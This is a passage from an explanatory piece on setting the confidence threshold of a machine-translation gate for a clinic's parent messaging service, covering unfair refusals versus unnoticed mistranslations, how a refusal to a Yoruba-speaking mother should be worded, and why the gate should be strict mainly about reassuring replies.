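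Lowering the threshold for Language B would replace some unfair refusals with mistranslations that nobody catches. Speakers of Language B already get more wrong answers than speakers of Language A. The gate accepts 220 bad translations per 1,000 messages in Language B and 60 in Language A. Only a better translator, a better estimator or more Yoruba-speaking staff can reduce both unfair refusals and mistranslations.

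### What a refusal should say

The refusal should be in the user's language, because one in English may be useless to them. A qualified person should have translated it in advance, because the clinic doesn't trust the outbound translator that would otherwise translate it. The system could use the language the parent chose when signing up, because automatic language identification can confuse closely related languages such as Kazakh and Kyrgyz. An audio version would help parents who speak Yoruba but don't read it comfortably.

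For the clinic, the English original might be: "Our system could not understand your message reliably. A nurse who speaks Yoruba will read it by 8 a.m. If your baby is not feeding, is hard to wake or has trouble breathing, do not wait. Go to the hospital now." This reply places the fault with the system, gives a time for the nurse's review, and gives instructions for the most dangerous cases without depending on a correct translation of the mother's message. It should also include a phone number for an interpreter and an English copy she can show to hospital staff.

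The refusal should not tell her to find a relative who speaks English. Under the American rule, a health provider can't require patients to bring their own interpreter, and it can rely on a child to interpret only temporarily in an emergency. The clinic should also keep the original message and pass it to the nurse, so the mother doesn't have to explain everything again.

The same preparation could make many refusals unnecessary. A translator could write a few questions in advance whose answers need no translation, such as "Has your baby fed in the last six hours? Reply 1 for yes or 2 for no." Common replies, such as asking a parent to come in today, could also come from a list that a translator has checked.

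### How strict the gate should be

The argument for a strict gate is that users and English-speaking staff are poor at catching fluent mistranslations. If the system accepts the clinic message, nobody later in the process is likely to notice the missing "not".

That argument assumes that diverted messages get better handling. A strict gate mostly causes delay if one overworked nurse reviews the diverted messages, and if nobody reviews them, it causes refusals that most harm the people with the fewest alternatives. Some of those people will then use a free online translator with no quality check, and staff may do the same. In the study by Mehandru and colleagues, 17% of the physicians used Google Translate every month when writing discharge instructions, and another 14% used it more often.

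It therefore makes sense for most clinics to be strict about reassuring answers and fairly lenient about the rest. A clinic should never rely on a doubtful translation to tell a mother to stay at home, but it can use one to tell her to come in or to send a question about opening hours to the right desk. If nurses can't keep up with the messages that even this rule diverts, the clinic needs more interpreters or a narrower service in that language, because lowering the threshold would only move the risk back to the parents.
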